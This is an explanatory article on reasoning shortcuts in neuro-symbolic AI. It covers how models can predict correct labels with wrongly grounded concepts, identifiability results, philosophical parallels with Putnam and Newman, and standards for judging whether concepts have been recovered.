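# When a neuro-symbolic model's learned concepts count as correct: recovery up to symmetry, and which unintended meanings do no harm

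## How a model can get every label right with the wrong concepts

Neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic reasoning, which derives conclusions from explicit logical rules. Engineers use it when predictions must follow rules that people can write down, such as traffic laws or arithmetic, but the input is something nobody can write rules for interpreting, such as a photograph. The network maps the input to a small set of *concepts*, which are discrete variables with ordinary names, such as "red light", "pedestrian" or the value of a handwritten digit. The rules then derive the prediction from these concepts.

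A neuro-symbolic model can give the right answer every time even when its concepts don't mean what their names suggest. Someone who sees that a model predicted "red light" and then "stop" will take this as the reason the car stopped, but the model's "red light" may stand for something else, and its answers won't reveal the problem. This matters because much of the appeal of these models rests on the names. The explanation begins with how engineers build and train them.

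### Two stages, with labels only at the end

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the problem, describes a design that most of these models share. A *concept extractor*, usually a neural network, maps an input x to a combination of concept values c. Fixed *rules*, written K, then derive the label y = β(c), where β is the function that the rules compute. Engineers write the rules beforehand, and training changes only the extractor.

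The extractor outputs probabilities, since a network is rarely certain of what a photograph contains. In DeepProbLog, a programming language that joins neural networks to probabilistic logic and is perhaps the best-known system of this kind, the probability of a label is the total probability of all the concept combinations from which that label follows:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), summed over every c with β(c) = y

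Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the correct labels. Each training example pairs an input with a label, such as a dashcam image marked "stop" or two handwritten digits marked "9". The examples seldom include the true concept values, because recording every light and pedestrian in every image is expensive. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) traces the whole difficulty to training on labels, which are only a proxy for the concepts behind them.

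Other systems join the two stages differently. Semantic Loss turns the rules into a training penalty, Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth, and Abductive Learning infers a plausible set of concepts from the label and trains the extractor on it. The choice affects speed and what happens when the extractor's output is uncertain. When the extractor gives full confidence to a single combination of concepts, however, all of these systems give the same label as ordinary logic.

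### A car that stops for the wrong reason

The standard illustration comes from BDD-OIA, a data set of dashcam images used to predict what the vehicle may do. The full task has about twenty concepts and four actions. Researchers often reduce it to a single rule, under which the car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian and may otherwise go.

Suppose a network recognises pedestrians and red lights perfectly but has its two outputs swapped, so that "pedestrian" responds to red lights and "red light" responds to pedestrians. The table compares this model with the intended one and with a third, whose "red light" output responds to either object and whose "pedestrian" output never responds.

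| What is on the road | Correct label | Concepts, as intended | Concepts, exchanged | Concepts, merged into "red light" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | go | neither | neither | neither |
| Red light only | stop | red light | pedestrian | red light |
| Pedestrian only | stop | pedestrian | red light | red light |
| Both | stop | both | both | red light |

The rule gives the correct label in every row with concepts from any of the three models, including the exchanged and merged ones.

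The intended model and the exchanged one have the same training loss even when the extractor is uncertain. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, the extractor assigns a probability of 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian, and treats the two as independent. The car may go only if both are absent, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so "stop" receives 0.92. If the two outputs are swapped, the product becomes 0.8 × 0.1 and "stop" still receives 0.92. The loss depends only on that probability, so it is identical for the two models on this image and every other.

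The concepts' names do not prevent the exchange in a neuro-symbolic model. In an ordinary logic program they do, in effect, because the programmer decides which facts go under which name. In a neuro-symbolic model, "red light" is a tag that an engineer has put beside one output of a network, and training determines what that output responds to. In the overview's example of digit addition, a programmer would set aside ten variables for the left digit and ten for the right, but the trained network may use the first ten for the right digit, since the sum comes out the same.

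### The concept map and the condition on it

A model's *grounding* is the meaning its trained extractor actually gives to each concept. Researchers compare groundings by writing each one as a *concept map*, α, which takes a scene's true concept values and returns the values the model predicts. In the exchanged model, α turns "red light only" into "pedestrian only" and the reverse. The intended grounding is the identity map, with α(g) = g for every true combination g.

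A concept map has to do one thing to survive training, which is to keep the labels right on the data. The *support* is the set of true concept combinations that occur in the training data. The condition is then

β(α(g)) = β(g), for every g in the support.

If the true concepts are replaced with the ones the model predicts, applying the rules must still give the true label. Any concept map other than the identity that meets this condition is an *unintended grounding*, which the literature calls a *reasoning shortcut*. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Teso and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic definition of a shortcut, as a distribution over concepts that reaches the highest possible likelihood on the training set but differs from the true distribution. In the simplest kind of shortcut, each true combination of concepts always goes to one predicted combination.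 The paper showed that counting these shortcuts amounts to counting the maps that meet the condition above.

In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) make the same distinction in terms of constraint solving. They call a mapping valid if it satisfies all the constraints, and define a shortcut as a valid mapping that is not the intended one. They note that the learner does not know the intended mapping, which is in the definition so that an analyst can ask whether the constraints would single it out.

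The condition does rule out some models. Consider a model that recognises red lights but never reports a pedestrian. It classifies a scene with a pedestrian and no red light as "neither", so the rule returns "go". That label is wrong, so training will push against this model. The label "go" fully determines the concepts, since it follows from only one combination, no red light and no pedestrian. "Stop" follows from three. If an extractor can learn any map, it may send each of the three stop scenes to any of the three stop combinations, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps that keep every label right, including the identity. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, give the general form of this count.

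Of the 26 unintended maps, 21 send at least two different scenes to the same predicted concepts. In such a *collapse*, two or more true concept values become one predicted value, and the difference between them is lost. The merged model in the table is an extreme case, because it predicts "red light" for all three stop scenes. The exchanged model has no collapse. Its concepts have the wrong names, but a person who knew about the exchange could still tell from them what was on the road. The merged model predicts the same concepts for a crossing child and a traffic light, so knowing how it merges them would not help.

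The condition applies only to scenes in the support, so if no training image showed a red light and a pedestrian together, it would not constrain that scene. A map could be correct for the other three scenes, send "both" to "neither", and still count as fitting the data perfectly, though the car would then drive on in the worst of the four cases. According to the overview, this sort of failure can arise even when the extractor has grounded every training scene as intended, because the network does not generalize what it has learned to a new combination.

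These definitions assume that the input determines the true concept values, that the concept values determine a single label, and that the rules are correct. Marconato and colleagues point out that common benchmarks satisfy all three assumptions. For example, a digit image shows one digit, and two digits have one sum. But a dashcam image taken in fog may not be enough to tell whether there is a pedestrian. Trained extractors also don't always correspond to a single map. One that labels some lone pedestrians correctly and others as red lights corresponds to a mixture of maps, and it too makes no mistakes under the stopping rule.

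### Why more examples do not settle it

In ordinary supervised learning, a model that has learned the wrong thing has usually seen too little data. More data usually fixes this, because some example eventually contradicts the wrong hypothesis. Whether more data can correct a neuro-symbolic model's concepts depends on where the ambiguity comes from.

Sometimes the wrong concepts fit every label because the training data has gaps. The overview gives a small example with handwritten digits, in which the same network reads each digit separately. The training set contains two sums: a 4 and a 5 make 9, and a 3 and a 2 make 5. The intended reading fits both sums, but so does one that takes 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. A thousand more images of the same two pairs, however varied the handwriting, would not rule out the wrong reading, because both readings would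 still give the correct sums. Adding two new pairs would rule it out. If two 5s make 10, then 5 must be read as 5, and so 4 must be read as 4. If a 5 and a 3 make 8, then 3 must be read as 3, and so 2 must be read as 2.

The traffic rule is different, because there is no missing example to add. The table already lists every combination of red light and pedestrian that can occur. However many images of these four scenes the training set contains, the exchanged model and the intended model give the same label on every one. Cleaner labels would not help either, because the exchanged model already agrees with the noiseless labels. Marconato, Teso and Passerini state that, even with noiseless data covering every combination, an extractor free to learn any map is sure to recover the true concepts only if each label follows from a single combination of concepts. They add that this is seldom the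 case.

Switching to another neuro-symbolic system does not help either, at least against maps that send each combination of concept values to one definite combination. All the systems give the same label once the concepts are certain, so the same maps of this kind are possible in each. Annotated concepts can help, as can a further rule that treats pedestrians and red lights differently, or an extractor whose design makes some maps impossible to learn. In the digit case, a network that processes one image at a time cannot mix up the left and right digits.

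In practice, networks often learn unintended groundings even though the intended one also fits the data. Marconato, Teso and colleagues trained several kinds of model on small tasks in which the data covered every combination of concepts, and kept only the models that fitted the labels almost perfectly. Most of these had acquired an unintended grounding unless the design of the extractor prevented it. Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, describe the problem as systematic and as invisible at the level of the labels. The evidence relies on benchmarks, some of which researchers built to study the problem. For example, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, assembled tasks that provably admit unintended groundings.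 How often such groundings occur in deployed systems is harder to say, as the overview acknowledges.

### Which promises survive

In their overview, Marconato and colleagues explain what can still be wrong when the labels are right by separating four benefits that people expect from neuro-symbolic models: performance, validity, reusability and interpretability.

An unintended grounding does not reduce performance, meaning label accuracy on data like the training data, because by definition it gets those labels right. The overview also counts validity, meaning that the outputs obey the rules, as safe. Systems that apply the rules when they make a prediction derive the label from whatever concepts the extractor supplies, so the label always fits the concepts. (Semantic Loss is an exception because it uses the rules only in training, so its outputs may break them on new inputs whether or not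 the grounding is correct.) But validity concerns only the relation between the predicted concepts and the predicted label. If a network fails to report a pedestrian on an unfamiliar stretch of road, "no red light, no pedestrian, go" is still a valid output. An engineer who hears that the model is guaranteed to respect the traffic rules could easily assume that the guarantee covers actual pedestrians, when it covers only the model's pedestrian variable.

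Whether a trained concept extractor can be reused in other tasks depends on the grounding of its concepts. The exchange of pedestrians and red lights did no harm because the training rule treats them alike, but a new rule may not. Further training on top of the old concepts is also at risk. The overview gives the example of engineers who teach the exchanged model that it must also stop at stop signs. The extractor may learn to equate stop signs with red lights, a concept that already has the wrong meaning. Formal verification is affected too. An analyst writes down a property in terms of concepts, for example that the vehicle always stops when there is a pedestrian, and a program checks whether the model satisfies it. With the exchanged extractor, the program would check what the vehicle does at red lights. The answer is the same under this rule, but the certificate would describe the vehicle's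 behavior around pedestrians, which nobody had checked.

Interpretability suffers most directly. When a pedestrian steps into the road, the exchanged model correctly stops but gives a red light as the reason, though there may be no traffic light in the picture. Someone who relies on such explanations to decide whether to trust or correct the model would be misinformed about the scene, even though the decision was right.

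Whether the exchange matters depends on who uses the model. The exchanged model is adequate for a company that wants only a stop-or-go signal under this one rule and will never look at the concepts. It is unacceptable to an accident investigator who reads its explanations, and dangerous for an engineer who fits its extractor to an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. The investigator and the engineer might accept the exchanged model if someone told them about the exchange, but nothing they could be told would make the merged model acceptable.

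## Why rules and labels cannot say which meaning was intended

The exchanged and merged models fit the training labels exactly as well as the intended one. Marconato and colleagues show that such alternatives exist whenever the rules assign the same label to two combinations of concepts, no matter how much data there is.

### Two extractors with the same likelihood

Let f* be the true extractor, the function that takes each input to the concepts it really shows, and let f be the trained one. Training maximises the likelihood, which is the probability the model gives to the correct labels. With unlimited data, the average logarithm of that probability splits into two parts:

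average of log p(y | x) = −H − D

H is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the input is known. It is a property of the data, so no choice of f changes it. D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true label probabilities and the model's, a standard measure of mismatch that is never negative and is zero only when the two agree. A model therefore has maximum likelihood exactly when D is zero, which means that

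β(f(x)) = β(f*(x)), for every input x that the data can contain.

The trained extractor followed by the rules must equal the true extractor followed by the rules. Both extractors appear only inside β, so any difference between them that the rules erase does not affect the likelihood.

Now suppose the rules give the same label to two different combinations, c and c′, and some images in the data show c. An extractor that returns c′ for those images and agrees with f* on all others still satisfies the equation, so it too has maximum likelihood, although it is wrong about every one of those images. An extractor could also return c′ for only some of them or, in a probabilistic system, divide its confidence between c and c′ in any proportion, so a single such pair produces infinitely many extractors with maximum likelihood. The extractor is therefore not *identifiable*, meaning that even unlimited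 examples would not determine it.

The result assumes that the network can learn any function from inputs to concepts. Yang and colleagues (2024), whose theorem Marconato and colleagues restate, make the same assumption and reach a similar conclusion by counting how many combinations a label rules out on average. Under the stopping rule, "go" rules out three of the four combinations and "stop" rules out one, so the average is two if both labels are equally common. The maximum is three, which requires each label to leave only one combination. Whenever the average is below the maximum, some extractor has zero loss on the labels and unbounded loss on the concepts. The concept loss is logarithmic, so it is infinite for any extractor that gives the truth zero probability, as both the exchanged model and the merged model do. The theorem therefore shows that concepts can be wrong, but not how much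 the error would matter.

### When labels are enough

There is also a positive result, which Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* for models that learn their rules as well as their concepts. Marconato and colleagues restate it for fixed rules. It makes the same three assumptions as the definition of an unintended grounding: deterministic concepts, deterministic labels and correct rules. The third, called *completeness*, also means that the label depends on the input only through the true concepts. The theorem also assumes *extremality*, which means that if two concept combinations lead to different labels, a model that divides its confidence between them cannot be as sure of any label as it would be if it committed to one of the combinations.

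Digit addition illustrates extremality. The pair (0, 1) gives the sum 1 and the pair (0, 2) gives the sum 2. A probabilistic system that puts half its confidence on each pair gives each sum a probability of one half, whereas full confidence in either pair would make its sum certain. DeepProbLog meets the condition, and Logic Tensor Networks meet it with suitable versions of "and" and "or". The 2025 paper states the condition as "no greater than", which would exclude nothing when labels are deterministic. Marconato and colleagues use the strict inequality, which the theorem requires.

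Under these assumptions, if a task admits no unintended grounding that maps each combination to exactly one combination, then every maximum-likelihood model has the true extractor. There are only finitely many such maps, and an analyst who has ruled them out does not need to check separately for extractors that mix several of them.

In a system like DeepProbLog, maximum likelihood requires the right label to have probability one, so the extractor can give probability only to combinations that share the scene's label. Choosing any one combination with nonzero probability for each scene therefore gives a definite map that gets every label right. If any of these choices could differ from the truth, there would be a definite unintended map, which the theorem assumes does not exist. The extractor must therefore give all its probability to the true combination.

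The 26 unintended maps under the stopping rule suggest that a task seldom meets that condition if the network is free to learn any map, so something else must usually reduce the number of maps first. In addition tasks, using one network to read each digit separately can do this, because the network must read a digit the same way wherever it appears. A network that read 7 as 6 would add two 7s to 12, which contradicts the label 14. The same argument works for every digit, so if the data include a pair of each digit, only the intended reading fits the labels. Marconato and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues (2023) generalised this argument to k inputs and showed that the concept error falls to zero with the label error, but only as fast as its k-th root. For two digits, a label error of 1 in 100 guarantees only a concept error on the order of 1 in 10.

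This protection disappears if the rule changes slightly, so that the label records only whether the sum is odd. A reading of the digits then keeps every label right if it preserves the parity of every digit or reverses it for every digit. In either case each digit has five permitted values, so there are 5¹⁰ readings of each kind, or about 19.5 million in total, and only one is intended.

Bortolotti and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on both tasks, giving it the correct rules and a network that processed one digit at a time. They scored labels and concepts by F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. On addition the model scored 0.98 for labels and 0.99 for concepts, but on parity it scored 0.99 and 0.43. On a third task, which sorts images of two to four simple objects into three classes by a logical formula, the scores were 0.99 and 0.25. We could not tell from the label scores alone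 which of the three models had learned its concepts.

### Where the intention enters

Both theorems refer to f*, which the analyst has to supply. Suppose an analyst of the stopping rule swapped two concepts in f*, so that "pedestrian" was true when the light was red and "red light" was true when a pedestrian was present. The images and labels would not change, because the rule treats the two concepts alike, and both theorems would still hold. There would still be 26 unintended maps, but one of them would now be the model that everyone else considers correct.

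Takemura and colleagues check for shortcuts with a program that must be given the intended mapping, which the learner lacks. The program first tests whether that mapping satisfies the rules and reports an error if it does not. It then excludes that mapping and searches for others. In one of their examples, a network has four outputs that should stand for the digits 0 to 3, and the only rules are that the first and last must add to 3 and that the middle two must add to 3. Eight one-to-one assignments satisfy both rules. A program can list all eight without being given the intended one, but the list does not show which one that is. Even if only one assignment satisfied the rules, a person would still have to confirm that it was the right one, since the rules might contain a mistake.

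The names in the rules cannot determine which meaning was intended either. If an engineer replaced "pedestrian" with "p17" in every rule, β would be the same function, and training from the same starting point would produce the same network.

### An older form of the argument

This problem arose earlier in philosophy. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that perception gives us knowledge only of the structure of the external world. We can know that things stand in relations with a certain pattern, but not what the things or the relations are. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that this is almost no knowledge. Any collection with enough members can be given the required structure by pairing its members with the elements of the pattern and counting two members as related whenever their partners are. So if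 we know only that some relations in the world have this structure, we know only how many things the world contains.

Takemura and colleagues give an example of a milder form of this difficulty. Three outputs should stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require the second to be one more than the first and the third one more than the second, counting in a circle so that 0 follows 2. The assignments (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all satisfy these rules, which fix the order of the values around the circle but not which output is 0. Swapping any two values breaks a rule, so an analyst who looked only for swaps would wrongly conclude that the meaning was settled.

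Hilary Putnam applied the argument to language in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), showing by example that the truth conditions of whole sentences do not determine what individual words refer to. Suppose that wherever some cat is on some mat and some cherry is on some tree, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees. Where a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, both words keep their usual reference. In all other cases, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to quarks. "A cat is on a mat" is then true in exactly the same situations as before. Putnam proved in general that permuting the objects and reinterpreting every predicate to compensate preserves the truth value of every sentence in every possible situation. In a neuro-symbolic model, labels correspond to truth values and concepts to words.

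An obvious reply is that words are causally linked to the world: people say "cat" because of cats, not cherries. Putnam answered that a causal theory of reference only adds more sentences, in which the word "cause" can also be reinterpreted. David Lewis, in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), thought this answer confused a constraint with a description of it. On a causal theory, what a word refers to depends on the actual causal links, whatever sentences about causation mean. Lewis relied more on *natural* properties. He held that some classes mark real divisions in the world, while most are arbitrary collections, like the class containing cherries in some situations and cats in others. Other things being equal, an interpretation that assigns natural classes to words is better than one that assigns arbitrary ones.

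*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Stevan Harnad, 1990) compares a program that manipulates symbols by their shape to someone trying to learn Chinese, as a first language, from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more symbols. Harnad proposed tying the elementary symbols to categories that a system learns to recognise from sensory input, and thought neural networks were natural candidates for learning them. A neuro-symbolic model is built in much this way, but the exchanged model shows that a symbol can be firmly connected to the wrong thing in the world.

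### How far the analogy holds

Putnam's permutation always works because he can reinterpret every predicate at once. An extractor trained with fixed rules has less freedom. It can change which inputs it labels "7", but it cannot change what addition does, so addition can sometimes determine the digits. The parallel with Putnam is closer when the model also learns its rules, because it can then permute its concept values and undo the permutation in the rules without changing any prediction. Bortolotti and colleagues count such a model as correct and leave users to work out afterwards which concept is which.

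The causal reply works better for networks than Putnam allowed for language, but it does not ensure that an output has the meaning the engineer intended. In the exchanged model, red lights cause the "pedestrian" output to switch on, so on a causal theory that output has a definite but wrong meaning, red lights. Putnam doubted whether anything fixes reference at all. Here the trained extractor fixes what each output responds to, and the open question is whether training will produce the intended meaning.

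The nearest counterpart to Lewis's natural properties is the tendency of networks to learn simple solutions. This would favour the intended concepts where they are also the simplest, but it seems to have done the reverse on the parity task. Reading every digit as 0 or 1 is simpler than telling ten digits apart, and it is enough for parity. DeepProbLog left about a third of the possible concept values unused on that task, and Bortolotti and colleagues take this sort of collapse as a strong hint of a bias towards simplicity. Networks have no special tendency to learn a distinction that people find natural if the task doesn't require it.

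The analogy fails most clearly over labelled examples. Putnam's critic cannot step outside language to check what "cat" refers to, but an engineer can show the network a picture of a pedestrian and see which output responds, or add the picture to the training set with its correct concept value. By Putnam's argument, the annotator's word "pedestrian" is itself open to reinterpretation. That may be a problem for the philosophy of language, but it does no harm here, because the engineer wants the model's concept to match the annotator's word, whatever gives that word its meaning. Lewis's distinction applies here too, since a rule that "pedestrian" means pedestrian would only be one more string for β to process, whereas a labelled picture bears on the extractor directly.

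### What can supply the intention

Some training methods improve concepts using the images alone. A reconstruction penalty, for example, requires the model to rebuild each image from its predicted concepts. This discourages collapse, because a model that reads 2 and 4 as the same digit can't rebuild both accurately. But a model that consistently uses "4" for 2 and "3" for 4 can rebuild both, so the penalty does not determine which name goes with which digit, and a person has to supply the names, directly or indirectly.

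Labelled concepts are the most direct source of information about the intended meaning. Training penalises the extractor when its output differs from the annotations, so swapping pedestrians and red lights increases the loss. Marconato and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, an extractor free to learn any map could fit every annotated combination and fail on the rest, so ruling out all unintended groundings would require annotating every combination. Engineers can also ask a pretrained vision-language model to annotate the images. A predicate's name then matters, because such a model has learned to associate words like "pedestrian" with pictures. But Marconato and colleagues point to evidence that these models sometimes misidentify even basic visual concepts, and the extractor would learn these errors.

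An engineer can build part of the intended meaning into a model's architecture by restricting what each concept can depend on. Applying the same network to each digit, for example, assumes that a digit's meaning does not depend on its position. Suppose the label is the exclusive-or of two bits, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. If the network reads both bits together, sixteen concept maps give the correct label for every input. If the same network reads each bit separately, only two remain, the intended map and the one that swaps 0 and 1. This architecture does not exclude the second map, because flipping both bits leaves their exclusive-or unchanged. Such a restriction is hard to impose on dashcam images, because the system must first isolate each object.

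Further tasks help if they treat the confused concepts differently. Marconato and colleagues return to the training set in which a 4 and a 5 make 9 and a 3 and a 2 make 5. Adding the products, 20 and 6, does not leave only the intended reading, as they claim it does, because exchanging 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 changes neither the sums nor the products. Pairing the sums with another task they consider, whether the first digit is greater than the second, is also not enough, since reading 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 fits both. All three tasks together leave only the intended reading, because the sum and product determine which two digits are present and the comparison determines their order. A new constraint in the same task can also help. If the rules state that a red and a green light cannot appear together, a model that exchanges pedestrians with red lights breaks them on a scene with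 a pedestrian and a green light, because it reports both lights at once. This works only if such scenes occur in the data.

The uses a person states for a model determine how much of the intended meaning it needs. Marconato and colleagues note that a vehicle deciding whether to stop may not need to know what type of obstacle is on the road, while a system that must generalise to new tasks may have to separate pedestrians from red lights. An engineer who plans an ambulance rule can state that requirement before collecting any annotations, then use them for that distinction. If she asks only for "correct concepts", she needs annotations for every distinction the names imply, including those that no rule, explanation or check will ever use.

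## Four standards for saying that a concept has been recovered

A company that wants only a stop signal and an engineer planning an ambulance rule would judge the same extractor differently. Among researchers, some count every departure from the intended meaning as a failure, while others accept a model whose concepts merely have the wrong names. Four standards cover most of these differences. Each is an *equivalence relation*, which sorts groundings into groups whose members count as the same. A model has recovered its concepts by a given standard if its grounding is in the same group as the intended one.

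- **Exact match.** Two groundings are equivalent only if they give the same concept values for every scene.
- **Match up to reordering and renaming.** Two groundings are equivalent if a person can turn one into the other by changing the order of the concepts and renaming the values of each concept one-to-one.
- **Match up to symmetry.** Two groundings are equivalent if a symmetry of the rules turns one into the other. Such a symmetry relabels whole combinations of concepts one-to-one and never changes the label.
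- **Match on stated uses.** Two groundings are equivalent if they give the same result in every use on a list.

When the rules are fixed, a grounding that passes exact match also passes the renaming standard, and one that passes the renaming standard also passes the symmetry standard. Matching on stated uses has no fixed place in this order, because it depends on which uses are listed.

### Sixteen groundings with perfect labels

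The exclusive-or task (XOR), in which the label is 1 when two bits differ, is small enough to test every grounding. Suppose the training data contain all four combinations and the extractor can learn any map. It can send each combination to any of the four, so there are 4⁴ = 256 maps. A map keeps the labels right only if it sends 00 and 11 each to 00 or 11, and 01 and 10 each to 01 or 10. That leaves two choices for each combination, or 2⁴ = 16 maps.

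The table lists all of them. The last column shows how each one does when reused in a new rule that needs the logical AND of the same two bits, which is 1 only for 11.

| Grounding | 00 becomes | 01 becomes | 10 becomes | 11 becomes | One-to-one? | AND is wrong for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | yes | none |
| Bits exchanged | 00 | 10 | 01 | 11 | yes | none |
| Both bits flipped | 11 | 10 | 01 | 00 | yes | 00, 11 |
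| Exchanged and flipped | 11 | 01 | 10 | 00 | yes | 00, 11 |
| Merges 01 and 10 | 00 | 01 | 01 | 11 | no | none |
| Merges 01 and 10 | 00 | 10 | 10 | 11 | no | none |
| Merges 01 and 10 | 11 | 01 | 01 | 00 | no | 00, 11 |
| Merges 01 and 10 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 00 | no | 00, 11 |
| Merges 00 and 11 | 00 | 01 | 10 | 00 | no | 11 |
| Merges 00 and 11 | 00 | 10 | 01 | 00 | no | 11 |
| Merges 00 and 11 | 11 | 01 | 10 | 11 | no | 00 |
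| Merges 00 and 11 | 11 | 10 | 01 | 11 | no | 00 |
| Merges both pairs | 00 | 01 | 01 | 00 | no | 11 |
| Merges both pairs | 00 | 10 | 10 | 00 | no | 11 |
| Merges both pairs | 11 | 01 | 01 | 11 | no | 00 |
| Merges both pairs | 11 | 10 | 10 | 11 | no | 00 |

Four of the groundings are one-to-one, and each either exchanges the bits, flips both, does both or does neither. The other twelve merge at least two combinations of bits. Four groundings are safe for AND. Two of these are one-to-one (the intended grounding and the exchange), and the other two merge 01 with 10, which does no harm because AND is 0 for both. Flipping both bits is one-to-one but not safe, because it makes AND true when both bits are 0 and false when both are 1. Whether a grounding is one-to-one is therefore a separate question from whether it is harmless, and the four standards differ mainly in which of the two they test.

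### Exact match

Marconato et al. and Takemura et al. both require an exact match. They define a shortcut as a failure in which a model fits the labels with any concepts other than the intended ones. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses Marconato et al.'s definition. By this standard, 15 of the 16 groundings in the table are failures.

Marconato and colleagues argue for exact match because it lets people reuse the concepts in another task, or read the model's explanations, without translating anything first. The exclusive-or task supports their argument, since only the intended one of the 16 groundings is safe for every later rule about the two bits.

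The standard's weakness is that it gives very different failures the same name. An extractor that swaps two bits is a shortcut, and so is the example in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, an extractor that returns (8, 2) for every pair of digits whose sum is 10 and never learns to read digits.

Marconato and colleagues trained models on the exclusive-or of three bits, and all 90 models that fitted the labels almost perfectly had learned a shortcut. That figure alone does not show whether the models had scrambled the names or lost information about the bits. In a later experiment on driving images, all the true combinations behind certain labels were mapped to a single predicted combination. Marconato and colleagues compare this to what happened in the three-bit models, so at least some of those had also lost information.

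When the extractor handled each bit separately, none of the models had a shortcut. If the same network reads each bit, this is because the only alternative to the intended reading is to flip all the bits, and flipping three bits changes their parity. Flipping two bits preserves parity, so the flip is still a shortcut in the two-bit task under this design.

*A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (He and Li, 2025) also compares learned concepts with the true ones, but averages over the data. Its *concept risk* is the probability that the extractor's output differs from the true concept on an input drawn from the data distribution. Its *neuro-symbolic risk* is the probability that the rules fail to derive the correct label from that output. The paper describes a shortcut as a mismatch between the two risks, so an error counts only if it raises concept risk on the data. If no image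 in the data shows a 9, reading 9 as 4 adds no concept risk, though the extractor fails exact match. This standard is reasonable for someone who will use the model only on similar data, but it doesn't protect anyone who uses it on other data.

Unlike exact match, concept risk measures degrees of failure, but the degrees can mislead. Suppose the four combinations of two bits are equally common. A grounding that reports 01 for both 01 and 10 is wrong on a quarter of scenes, one that swaps the bits is wrong on half, and one that flips both is wrong on all of them. The first scores best of the three even though it permanently loses the distinction between 01 and 10, and the last scores worst even though a person could correct it by reading every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

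He and Li avoid this comparison by assumption. In their main analysis, an extractor must give two inputs the same output exactly when they show the same concept, so it cannot collapse different concepts into one. They then show that the expected concept error with unlimited data is at most d/L, where L is the number of concept values and d is the number of those on which the remaining solutions do not all agree. For digit addition with enough pairs in the data, d is zero. For the exclusive-or of two bits read by one network, there are two solutions, the intended one and the flip, which disagree on both values. The bound is then 2/2 = 1, which rules out no error rate, and the flipped solution does get every bit wrong.

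Takemura and colleagues also restrict their analysis to one-to-one mappings by default, because each output of a classifier should stand for exactly one concept. They say that this loses no generality for deciding whether any shortcut exists, but that holds only if the uniqueness check covers all mappings, including those that collapse several concepts into one. Suppose two outputs should stand for 0 and 1, and the only rule is that the first value may not exceed the second. The mappings (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) all satisfy the rule, but only (0, 1) is one-to-one. A search among one-to-one mappings would therefore find no shortcuts, although an extractor could still collapse both concepts into one. Their program can also search all mappings, and they report both counts in their experiments. Anyone who relies on a certificate that a task has no shortcuts should check which search produced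 it.

### Match up to reordering and renaming

Exact match makes little sense when a model learns its rules along with its concepts, because nothing then ties a concept value to a name. Bortolotti and colleagues give an example from digit addition, in which a model trained without concept labels learned its own table of sums. The table gave 8 for "0" and "0" because the model's symbol "0" stood for the digit 4, and it gave 0 for "7" and "7" because "7" stood for 0. Once the researchers matched the symbols to the digits, the table was ordinary addition. By exact match the model got nearly everything wrong, but it could add, and it had a separate symbol for each digit.

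Their definition of *intended semantics* allows for this. It applies to the pair (α, β), where α is the concept map and β is the rule layer that the model has learned. The true rules are β*. The pair has the intended semantics if there is a reordering P of the concepts, and for each concept an invertible function that renames its values (together written ψ), such that

α(g) = ψ(P(g)) for every true combination g, and

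β(c) = β*(P⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c))) for every predicted combination c.

By the first equation, each learned concept corresponds to exactly one true concept, up to the names of its values. Bortolotti and colleagues call this *disentanglement*. By the second, the learned rules must undo the renaming and the reordering and then apply the true rules, for every combination of concept values, including those that never occur in training. Substituting one equation into the other gives β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g, so a model with the intended semantics also predicts correctly on unfamiliar combinations. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that the definition gives an equivalence relation.

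Renaming the concepts can require a matching change to the rules. Flipping only the first of two bits is a renaming, so it meets the condition on concepts, but under a fixed exclusive-or rule it would make every label wrong. A model that learns its rules can compensate by returning 1 when the bits match, and with that rule it has the intended semantics. Of the 168 pairs of definite concept maps and rule tables that give the correct label for every combination of bits, eight meet both requirements, because there are two orders for the bits and two ways of naming the values of each. The other 160 are *joint reasoning shortcuts*, in which the concepts, the rules or both are wrong in a way that renaming cannot fix.

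Researchers who study rule learning use this standard when they match concepts to annotations after training. Bortolotti and colleagues cite Daniele and colleagues (2023) and Tang and Ellis (2023) as examples. The argument for the standard is that the names were arbitrary, and a person who needs them can recover them from labelled examples. Disentanglement makes this easy because the person can match concepts one at a time.

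With three bits, a grounding can keep all the information and still be hard to read. For example, one grounding swaps 011 with 101 and leaves the other six combinations alone. Both contain two ones, so they have the same exclusive-or and every label stays correct. But the first output matches the first bit in six scenes and contradicts it in two, and you need the other outputs to tell which case applies. Renaming single concepts can't fix this, so the grounding fails this standard even though it loses no information.

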